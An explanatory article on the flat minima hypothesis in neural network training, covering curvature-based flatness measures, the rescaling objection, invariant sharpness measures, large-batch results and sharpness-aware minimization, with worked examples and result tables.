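# The flat minima hypothesis: do flatter loss basins generalize better?

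## What is a flat minimum, and why would it generalize better?

According to the flat minima hypothesis, a neural network does better on new data when its error on the training data stays low as its weights move a little. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for the idea from information theory in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and built a training method on it. The idea drew wide attention from 2016, when experiments appeared to show that a common way of speeding up training leads networks into sharp minima and reduces their accuracy. Researchers still disagree about how to measure flatness and whether it causes good generalization or merely accompanies it.

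### Loss, curvature and three measures of flatness

A neural network turns an input x into an output f(x) through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the weights, and they start out random. Training adjusts the weights, written together as a vector w, to lower the training loss, which is the average error over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

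Here yᵢ is the correct answer for xᵢ, and ℓ measures the mismatch between answer and output, for instance as a squared difference. Training computes the slope of L with respect to every weight, takes a small step downhill and repeats. Ideally it ends near a minimum, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss. Generalization is how well the trained network performs on data outside the training set, and the generalization gap is the difference between its training and test performance. A large network has many weight settings with training loss near zero, and these can perform quite differently on new data, so training loss alone is not enough to identify the ones that generalize well.

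Flatness might. At a minimum w* the slope is zero, so the first thing that matters for a small change δ is the curvature:

L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λ of each one gives the curvature in that direction. A step of length r along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λr², so a step of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss when λ = 1 and 0.5 when λ = 100. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Nearly every minimum is therefore flat in most directions, and a sharp one is steep in relatively few.

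Researchers usually measure flatness in one of three ways. The first is the volume of the region around the minimum in which the loss stays below some threshold. In the quadratic approximation, this region is an ellipsoid. For a permitted rise of ε, its half-axis along each eigenvector of the Hessian is √(2ε/λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so higher curvature in any direction reduces the volume. The second is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. If every weight receives independent random noise of variance σ², the loss rises on average by ½σ² times the trace. The third is the highest loss within a small radius ρ of the minimum, which exceeds the loss at the minimum by about ½λ_maxρ², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

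These measures can give conflicting results. A minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01 in two directions has the same low-loss volume as one with curvatures 1 and 1, but its trace is 50 times as large and its worst-case rise 100 times as large. All of these measures also depend on how the network's weights are scaled.

### Flat minima as short descriptions

The original argument for flatness rests on the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), explain it with a sender and a receiver. Both can see the inputs, but only the sender can see the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and a correction for each wrong output. The best model makes the whole message shortest. A network with very elaborate weights needs few corrections but takes many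 bits to send, and MDL predicts that it will do worse on new cases. Hinton and van Camp observed that the usual penalty on large weights ignores how precisely each weight must be given, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". A weight that can be imprecise without harming the predictions should take fewer bits to send.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned that remark into a definition of flatness. They first fix a tolerable error, a level of training loss that counts as good enough. Any weight vector below that level is an acceptable minimum. Around it they draw a box with one edge per weight, as large as possible, such that all the weights can move anywhere inside the box at the same time and the loss still stays tolerable. Half the length of an edge, Δwᵢ, is the precision that weight i needs. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then

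B = Σ −log₂ Δwᵢ

A weight with a half-width of 0.25 takes 2 bits to specify, since 0.25 is 2⁻², while one with a half-width of 0.001 takes about 10. A network of 1,000 weights therefore needs 2,000 bits at the larger half-width and roughly 10,000 at the smaller. Minimizing B is the same as maximizing the volume of the box, so the flattest acceptable minimum has the shortest description.

Their argument that a short description generalizes well depends on two assumptions. They compare the distribution over weights that results from learning the training set with the one that would result from learning all the data. The closeness assumption is that every minimum of the training loss lies near a peak of the second distribution; otherwise, we would learn nothing about new data from training. The flatness assumption is that those peaks are not sharp, which holds if modelling the data does not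 require an exact value for every weight.

Suppose that the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss, but its minimum is shifted by a distance s along a direction with curvature λ. At the training minimum, the loss on new data is then about ½λs² above its lowest value, so the increase is larger where the curvature is higher. This argument assumes that s does not depend on λ, but in classical large-sample statistics it does. When a correct model is fitted to n examples by maximum likelihood, the squared shift along each eigenvector averages 1/(nλ), so the expected increase in loss is 1/(2n) in every direction and flatness gives no advantage. This calculation does not refute the hypothesis, because neural networks have many eigenvalues near zero and so violate the conditions of the classical theory (singular models of this kind also have their own version of MDL). It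 does show that the argument is weakest in its assumption about how the steepness of a direction relates to how far new data move the optimum along it.

### Flat minimum search

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training method, flat minimum search, minimizes the training loss plus a multiple of B. Boxes of equal volume can have very different shapes, so they also require that moving any one weight to the edge of the box change the network's outputs by the same amount. A weight with little influence on the outputs therefore gets a wide interval, and an important weight gets a narrow one. They chose this condition because, for a given volume, the resulting shape minimizes the expected length of the description of the box's center. Without it, the method would reduce to an older, cruder one that only penalizes the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. The penalty involves second derivatives,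 but the computation it requires grows no faster with the number of weights than that of ordinary training.

Their first test was to classify points in the plane by whether the first coordinate was above zero. The networks learned from 200 training points with some noise in the positions and 5% of the labels wrong. Because of the noise, even the best possible classifier would get 9.27% of points wrong. They trained ten pairs of networks, using ordinary training for one network in each pair and flat minimum search for the other, with the same starting weights. On 120,000 test points, the error rate was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above 9.27% with ordinary training and 0.00 to 0.25 points above it with flat minimum search. The networks trained with flat minimum search had only one active hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant second coordinate.

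The result is clear, but the task suits the method because the right answer is about as simple as a network can express. The ordinary networks also had no safeguard against overfitting and went on learning the mislabeled points. In a harder second comparison, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber predicted movements of the DAX, the German stock index, from 24 to 320 training examples. They tested flat minimum search against ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, and a pruning method called optimal brain surgeon. Flat minimum search did up to 63% better than the best of these. The longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), restates the argument in Bayesian terms, using a prior over the functions a network computes instead of a prior over its weights.

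In *Unsupervised coding with Lococode* (1997), the same two researchers applied the method to networks trained to reproduce small images made of ten possible bars. It switched off 15 of the 25 hidden units and left ten that each detected one bar. Ordinary training did not produce this structure. In these early experiments the method produced both flatter minima and simpler networks, so the results do not show which of the two helps on new data.

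### Large batches and sharp minima

Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss at each step from a random batch, typically of 32 to 512 examples, rather than from all the data. Larger batches let more processors share the work of a single step, but practitioners had noticed that they tend to give worse test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) attributed this to the sharpness of the minima reached with large batches in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*.

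They trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained each network with batches of 256 and with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR), and repeated each run from five random starts. They continued training until the loss stopped improving, and both versions of each network fitted the training data almost perfectly. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss they could reach by changing each weight wᵢ by at most 0.001 × (|wᵢ| + 1), then expressed the increase as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

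| Network | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Points lost | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, large batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (MNIST) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 | 1.23 | 205.14 | 167 |
| F2 (TIMIT) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 | 1.39 | 310.64 | 223 |
| C1 (CIFAR-10) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 | 28.58 | 707.23 | 25 |
| C2 (CIFAR-10) | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 | 8.68 | 925.32 | 107 |
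| C3 (CIFAR-100) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 | 29.85 | 258.75 | 9 |
| C4 (CIFAR-100) | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 | 12.83 | 421.84 | 33 |

The large-batch solution is sharper and less accurate in all six cases. A sharpness of 205 on F1 means that tiny changes to the weights can raise a loss near zero to about 2, close to the 2.3 of a network that assigns equal probability to all ten digits. However, Keskar and colleagues sampled around the large-batch solutions and found that the loss rises steeply in only about 5% of the directions.

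In a second experiment, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each one, and started a large-batch run from every saved point. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with low accuracy, like ordinary large-batch training. Runs that started later ended in flatter minima with higher accuracy. Small-batch training apparently finds a flat region at some stage, and large-batch training can then descend into it without harming accuracy.

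The cause they proposed is noise in the slope estimated from each batch, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. A random step that carries the weights out of a narrow basin would change little in a wide one. Small-batch training would therefore keep leaving sharp basins until it reached one too wide to leave, while large-batch training would settle in the first basin it reached. Consistent with this, the small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch solutions.

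Later theory supports much of this. Huang and Deng note that the noise is strongest along the steepest directions, which makes sharp basins especially hard to stay in. Step size also matters. A step of size η multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so any direction with λ above 2/η is unstable. Training on the full data set raises the largest λ to about that limit, and batch noise keeps it lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives how much lower, and confirms in four kinds of network that the difference depends on batch size. But SGD does not always favor flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives an exactly solvable model in which SGD moves toward minima where its gradients fluctuate least. When the label noise is uneven, these minima can be arbitrarily sharp even though much flatter minima with the same loss exist.

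### Does sharpness account for the lost accuracy?

The link from sharpness to accuracy is the weaker part of Keskar's case. On F1, sharpness rises 167-fold and accuracy falls by 0.22 points, while on C3, sharpness rises 9-fold and accuracy falls by 3.13 points. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the rise in sharpness and the drop in accuracy is about −0.14, too weak to indicate a relation among six cases. Error rates on digits are low to begin with, so the relative rise in error might be a fairer comparison, but using it only moves the correlation to +0.14. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) found much the same on MNIST with a different sharpness measure. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised sharpness about 185-fold, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%.

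Keskar and colleagues also reported a result that fits poorly with their thesis, because it suggests that a minimum can be sharp by their measure and still give good accuracy. When they enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and mirrored images, large-batch training nearly matched small-batch training on two of the four image networks and slightly beat it on the other two. On C2, large-batch training reached 90.26% accuracy, against 89.82% for small-batch training. The sharpness of its solution was still 469, about half the earlier figure but more than 50 times that of the small-batch solution without the extra images.

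More training data can reverse the relation between flatness and generalization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the volume of minima and reproduced the batch-size effect on a fixed data set. Larger batches led to smaller minima, which did worse on test data. But across training sets of different sizes, the smaller minima did better. This suggests that flatness may be useful for comparing solutions to the same problem but means little across different loss surfaces.

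Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the lost accuracy instead to large-batch training making too few updates. In one pass through the data, a batch size of 4,096 gives 1/32 as many updates as a batch size of 128. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, whatever the batch size, so a run with few updates ends close to where it started. For large-batch training, they therefore multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes, computed the network's internal normalization on sub-batches of 128, and trained for as many updates as the small-batch run.

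The loss of accuracy disappeared. On Keskar's C3, accuracy was 61.25% with small batches and 51.50% with large ones. The first two changes raised the large-batch accuracy to 57.5%, and equalizing the number of updates raised it to 63.20%. F1, C1 and two of the three more modern networks in the same comparison also ended slightly above their small-batch scores, while the third fell short by 0.13 points. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that at a high learning rate the final accuracy keeps improving through long stretches in which the validation error does not visibly change.

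This rules out batch size as the root cause, but flatness could still matter. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that it does, and reasoned that a wide minimum lies far from the starting point and takes many updates to reach. They tabulated accuracy but not sharpness, so we don't know whether their repaired networks reached flatter minima. The repair keeps the number of updates equal, so a batch 32 times as large needs 32 times as many passes through the data and about 32 times the computation. Because training takes just as many steps, the larger batch no longer shortens it.

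Large batches still reduce accuracy in ordinary use. In *Tula*, Tyagi and Wang (2026) report that test accuracy fell as batch size grew in four image networks. AlexNet, for example, dropped from 82% to 37% when the batch size rose from 128 to 2,048. Drops that large probably come more from poor optimization than from the shape of the final basin, and scaling the gradients improved accuracy by about 9% on average over standard large-batch training. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) found that a larger batch led to a sharper endpoint and a wider generalization gap in two networks on CIFAR-10. Across optimizers, however, the relation reversed, and the optimizer with the flattest endpoint had the widest gap.

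Batch size affects language models differently. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how large the batch can get before the loss suffers, using the open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. The limit is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and levels off at around 4,096 documents. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the limit rose, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps. Keskar and colleagues had suggested a similar schedule based on their warm starts. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tried batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that small batches did as well or better for the same computation. With careful tuning, a small GPT-2 model reached about the same loss at batch sizes of 1 and 512. Marek and colleagues point out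 that language models, unlike image networks, do not go through their data many times, and that training stops far short of convergence. If so, the network never settles into a minimum, and the shape of the basin at the end of training can explain little about which batch size works best.

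## Does flatness mean anything if the weights can be rescaled?

Many different settings of a network's weights can give the same function, and the loss can rise slowly around one setting and steeply around another. These settings generalize equally well, because generalization depends only on the function. Dinh et al. (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that the common measures of flatness cannot by themselves explain generalization.

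### One function, many curvatures

Their main argument concerns networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. If we multiply every weight in one layer by α and divide every weight in the next layer by α, the two changes cancel, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

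The Hessian does change. Write the weights of the two layers as w₁ and w₂. Since L(αw₁, w₂/α) = L(w₁, w₂) everywhere, differentiating twice gives the Hessian at the new point:

H′ = DHD, where D is diagonal, with 1/α for each weight in w₁ and α for each weight in w₂

Curvature within the first layer falls by a factor of α², curvature within the second rises by the same factor, and the mixed terms do not change.

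The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, b·ReLU(ax), trained on a single data point with input 1 and correct answer 1. For positive a and b, the loss is L(a, b) = (ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and its Hessian has the rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). One eigenvalue is zero, in the direction along the curve ab = 1. The other is 2(a² + b²), which equals 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Both points give the function ReLU(x), so they have the same error on any test set, although one is 50 times as sharp as the other.

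### What rescaling does to each measure

Volume fails as a measure of flatness because the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume. In the example, the points with loss below ε form a band around the curve ab = 1. The band gets thinner as a grows, but its area increases with the logarithm of a, without limit. For larger networks, Dinh and colleagues start from a small box of low loss around the minimum. Rescaling the weights moves the box to other places where the loss is equally low. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the box's volume can grow without limit. If they have the same number, its volume stays constant, but infinitely many non-overlapping rescaled copies fit into one connected low-loss region.

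Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box does have a finite volume. In the example, the box has the same area at both points because it is ten times as long in one direction and a tenth as long in the other. The areas match only because the two layers have the same number of weights. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α multiplies the volume of the box by α to the power n₁ − n₂. With 1,000 weights in the first layer and 100 in the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's makes the volume 2⁹⁰⁰ times as large. This shortens the description of the weights by 900 bits without changing the function.

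Rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is nonzero. Such a Hessian has at least one positive diagonal entry, and we can make that entry as large as we like by shrinking the layer it belongs to. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are at least as large as any diagonal entry, so they grow with it. Allowing for a few steep directions doesn't solve the problem. In a deeper network, we can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this can raise at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound at the same time.

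Rescaling gives every good function sharp versions, but it cannot always make a bad function's minimum arbitrarily flat. If t₁ and t₂ are the parts of the trace that belong to the two layers, the trace after rescaling is t₁/α² + α²t₂, which never falls below 2√(t₁t₂). In the example, this lower limit is 4, reached when a = b.

To raise the worst loss within a radius ρ, Dinh and colleagues shrink one layer until its norm equals ρ. The neighborhood then includes a point where that layer is zero and the network ignores its input, so the worst loss is at least that of the best constant answer. In the example, with a radius of 0.1, the worst loss is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), where b can reach zero.

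Keskar and colleagues limited the change in each weight to a multiple of |wᵢ| + 1, which partly corrects for scale. The worst loss within these limits is about 9 times as high at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), while the curvature is 50 times as high. They also ran the search for the worst loss in randomly chosen subspaces of the weights. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with this version by rescaling alone.

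### Changing the coordinates

Their more general argument also applies to networks without ReLU units. The weights are only one of many possible sets of coordinates for a family of functions. If w = g(η) for new coordinates η, and J is the matrix of first derivatives of g, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ in the new coordinates. For example, if we store a positive weight w as its logarithm, the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by w². Two minima with curvature 1, at w = 10 and w = 0.1, then have curvatures of 100 and 0.01.

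Practitioners routinely reparameterize networks. Weight normalization, for example, writes a weight vector as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the function, so scaling v can make the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily high or low. Scaling v can also make the worst loss in a random subspace arbitrarily low, which could not be shown for rescaling the weights in the original parameterization.

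*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) points out that a change of coordinates is a different problem from rescaling and has a standard solution. Curvature is always relative to a unit of distance, and a matrix G, called the metric, defines that unit at each point. When the coordinates change, G changes with them, and the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, stay the same. For example, replacing a weight w with its logarithm multiplies the curvature by w², but G also becomes w², so the two factors cancel.

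This does not help with rescaling, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave aside. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different places in the same space, and ordinary distance has the same G at both, so the curvatures remain 4 and 200.02. They could be equal only if the unit of distance varied with the weights.

### How far the objection reaches

The argument refutes the claim that a network must lie in a flat minimum, by the usual measures, to generalize well. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the argument casts significant doubt on flatness as a reliable predictor of generalization. But the rescaled networks are constructed rather than found by training, and a flatness measure could still be informative about the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalize well tend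 to be flatter.

Training is more likely to reach some equivalent points than others. In the example, small gradient steps change a² and b² by the same amount, so a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.4), where the difference is 0.09, ends near (1.02, 0.98) and cannot reach (10, 0.1), where the difference is 99.99. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also rules out the sharp versions. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, note that rescaling preserves the network's error but not the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 50 times as high at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so the sharp point is no longer a minimum of the error plus the penalty.

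Researchers can also remove the rescaling symmetry before measuring flatness. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) scaled the weights into each hidden unit to norm 1 and compensated in the next layer. They compared solutions from ordinary SGD, from an algorithm designed to find flat minima, and from starting points designed to produce poor generalization. The flatter solutions still did better on test data. Differences in scale therefore cannot explain the whole correlation between flatness and generalization, but comparing solutions selected in this way cannot establish that flatness causes better generalization.

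### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, instead adjusted the neighborhood to the weights. Their adaptive sharpness allows large weights to move further than small ones:

S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

The division is element by element, so ρ limits the relative change in the weights. In the example, a relative radius of 0.1 gives a worst loss of about 0.02 at both points.

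To prove this in general, let C be a diagonal matrix of positive factors such that L(Cv) = L(v) for every weight vector v. The neighborhood of Cw contains every perturbation δ with ‖δ/(C|w|)‖ ≤ ρ. Substituting δ = Cδ′ cancels the factors in C and leaves ‖δ′/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, which is the condition for the neighborhood of w. The loss becomes L(Cw + Cδ′) = L(C(w + δ′)) = L(w + δ′). Both neighborhoods therefore give the same set of losses and the same maximum.

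In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for numerical stability, which makes the invariance approximate. Keskar's limits follow the same rule with a constant of 1.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that Dinh's criticism does not apply to adaptive sharpness, although they find that adaptive sharpness predicts test error poorly. They also find that it still depends on the scale of the last layer. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging that layer's weights makes it more confident without changing its predictions, and both the loss and the adaptive sharpness fall toward zero. Dividing the class scores by their standard deviation removes this effect.

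The proof covers only rescaling of individual weights, but networks have other symmetries. In an attention layer, the product of two weight matrices determines how strongly each input position draws on the others. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, but it mixes the weights, which changes the sizes used to compute adaptive sharpness.

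### Relative flatness

Another way to correct for scale is to multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. The simplest version, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019), multiplies the squared norm of one layer's weights by either the largest eigenvalue or the trace of that layer's Hessian. Multiplying the layer's weights by α multiplies the squared norm by α² and divides the curvature by α², so their product stays the same. In the example, the value for the first layer is a² × 2b² = 2 at every minimum.

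They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with various starting weights and batch sizes, then rescaled the layers of each trained network by random factors between 5 and 25. After the rescaling, the ordinary Hessian measures correlated only very weakly with generalization error. The corrected measure's correlation did not change, and was 0.91 for the version that uses the trace. Ordinary measures can therefore work only if training leaves the compared networks at similar scales.

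This first version still changes if we rescale a single hidden unit rather than a whole layer. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, replaced it with

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

Here wₛ is the row of weights into unit s of the chosen layer, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the result unless that unit feeds the chosen layer, and standardizing the outputs of the units that do removes this exception.

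The formula comes from an argument about why flatness might matter. If φ is the vector of features that enters the layer, then w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ for any matrix A. Changing the features in proportion to their size is equivalent to changing the weights in proportion to theirs, so a network that tolerates such weight changes also tolerates inputs whose features differ slightly from those in training. For this to imply good generalization, the training examples must be representative, and nearby points in feature space must have the same correct answer. In experiments on artificial data, the correlation between relative flatness and generalization weakened and eventually disappeared as the second condition failed. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends the formula to convolutional image networks and keeps the invariance to rescaling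 single units.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that a simplification used in practice loses part of this invariance. For the last layer of a classifier, researchers replace κ with an upper bound that contains the squared norm of all the weights. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes neither the predictions nor κ. However, it can make the bound arbitrarily large. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights centered on zero.

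The effect is small in networks that haven't been shifted after training. In these, Opazo measured bounds at most 12% above the centered value. The effect matters when the bound becomes part of the training objective. Opazo took pairs of networks that made the same predictions, one of which had been shifted to make its bound 100 times as high, and gave both the same training step. Afterward, in all five pairs of fully trained image networks, the two networks differed by at least 0.99 in at least one predicted probability. Subtracting the average weight vector first prevents this.

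Adaptive sharpness has the same weakness. If two classes have weights 1 and −1 on a single feature of size 1, their scores differ by 2, and changing each weight by 10% can alter this difference by up to 0.2. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the predictions the same, but changing each weight by 10% can now alter the difference by up to 2.

### Distance between predictions

The most principled unit of distance is the change in the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix measures it:

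F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for input x, and the slopes are with respect to the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* defines sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H. Under a change of coordinates, F becomes JᵀFJ and H becomes JᵀHJ, so J cancels in the trace. Rescaling the weights also leaves the trace unchanged, because its effects on F and H cancel in the same way.

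The measure needs the inverse of F, which doesn't exist if some change of the weights leaves every prediction the same. Rescaling, the symmetry the measure should handle, is such a change, so F has no inverse in any ReLU network. Overparameterized networks have many more such directions. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes how F loses rank along the whole set of weights that fit the data exactly. Singular learning theory deals with this case directly, and its local learning coefficient is invariant without needing an inverse.

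Kristiadi and colleagues describe two workarounds for when F can't be inverted. The pseudoinverse ignores the directions in which F is zero, but researchers use it mostly in theory. In practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, which makes F invertible but makes the result depend on the coordinates again. The experiments in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* used this second method and kept only the diagonal of F. The resulting values still changed under rescaling, but much less than the ordinary trace did. On MNIST, they were roughly 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, so the correction barely changed how the networks ranked in that comparison.

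A perfect inverse would have a drawback of its own. If a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies and its errors are unrelated to the slopes of its outputs, F and H are equal at the minimum, as Shoham and colleagues show. The trace of F⁻¹H over the remaining directions is then just the number of those directions, however steep they are. Shoham and colleagues accept this consequence and propose a smoothed count, the soft rank:

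Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + c)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H, and c is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue far above c adds almost 1 to the soft rank, and one far below c adds almost nothing. In the example, with c = 1, the soft rank is 0.8 at (1, 1) and 0.995 at (10, 0.1). As c shrinks toward 0, both values approach 1, because rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are nonzero.

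Under the same conditions, the expected generalization gap is the soft rank divided by the number of training examples n, when n is large. This agrees with the classical calculation, in which every direction adds the same amount to the gap whatever its curvature. Flatness then becomes a count of the directions that the data constrain. For models that do not meet the conditions, the gap also depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Shoham and colleagues argue that one cannot determine this from training data once a network has overfitted.

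## Does seeking flatness improve test accuracy, and does flatness predict it?

Training networks toward flat regions of the loss raises test accuracy, sometimes by two percentage points or more on image tasks. It is much less clear that flatness causes the improvement. Among trained networks, flatness poorly predicts which will do best on new data.

### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a training method that lowers the worst loss near the weights instead of the loss at the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the weights w that solve

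min over w of [ max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] + c‖w‖²

The last term is ordinary weight decay. Finding the exact maximum at every step would cost too much, so SAM treats the loss within the radius ρ as a straight slope. The highest point then lies in the direction of the gradient. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples at the current weights w.
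2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and take a normal downhill step with the second gradient.

Take the loss L(a, b) = (10a² + b²)/2, which has curvature 10 along a and 1 along b. At (0.1, 1), the gradient (10a, b) is (1, 1), so ordinary training would change both weights by the same amount. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves uphill to about (0.171, 1.071), where the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07), and uses that second gradient for its update. The second gradient is larger than the first by about 0.71 along a and 0.07 along b, in proportion to the curvatures. In general, it is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the first gradient and H is the Hessian.

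This loss has only one minimum, so SAM reaches the same point by a different path. SAM favors flatter minima when a loss has many, as with (ab − 1)² from the previous section. On that loss, ordinary training with small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. Near the curve ab = 1, SAM shrinks this difference by a fraction of about 4ηρ² per step, where η is the learning rate, so the parameters drift along the curve toward (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

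The second gradient doubles the computation in each step. An exact derivative of the objective would also include a term for how the uphill move depends on w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and keeping it lowered accuracy in a small test.

Later variants of SAM change the uphill step. ASAM uses the neighborhood from adaptive sharpness, so larger weights move further. F-SAM subtracts a running average of past gradients from the current batch's gradient and perturbs the weights only along the remainder, which is specific to that batch.

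### The bound behind the method

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about networks with randomly drawn weights. We fix a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and choose another distribution Q after training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

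KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. Let P be a broad Gaussian around zero and Q a Gaussian around the trained weights. Widening Q brings it closer to P and shrinks the second term, but also raises the average training loss unless the minimum is flat. This resembles the description-length argument, in which weights that tolerate imprecision take fewer bits to describe.

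To get a statement about a single network, Foret and colleagues assume that random noise in the weights does not lower the test loss on average. They also replace the average training loss under noise with the worst loss within ρ. For a network with k weights, this gives

test loss ≤ max L(w + ε) + √[(k log(1 + c′‖w‖²/ρ²) + logarithmic terms) / (n − 1)]

where c′ is close to 1 for large networks. The bound is valid but says almost nothing about real networks. With 5 million weights and 50,000 examples, the square root exceeds 1 as soon as the norm of the weights passes about a tenth of ρ. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so it then allows any test loss at all. A typical ρ is 0.05, and no useful network of that size has weights with a norm of 0.005. The proof also needs only the average loss under noise, so it gives no reason to prefer SAM's worst-case perturbation to a random one.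 In the experiments, the worst-case perturbation worked better.

### How much accuracy SAM gains

Foret and colleagues replaced the usual optimizer with SAM when training a range of image classifiers. For the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, they gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation, and reported the better result from ordinary training.

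| Network and data | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet with heavy regularization, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet (best run) | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.39% |

The gains from SAM are consistent, but smaller for networks that already had strong regularization. They also depend on the amount of training compute. On ImageNet, 100 epochs of SAM take about as much compute as 200 epochs of ordinary training, and for ResNet-50 the error was 22.5% with SAM and 22.3% without. With twice as much compute for each, the error was 21.4% with SAM and 22.3% without.

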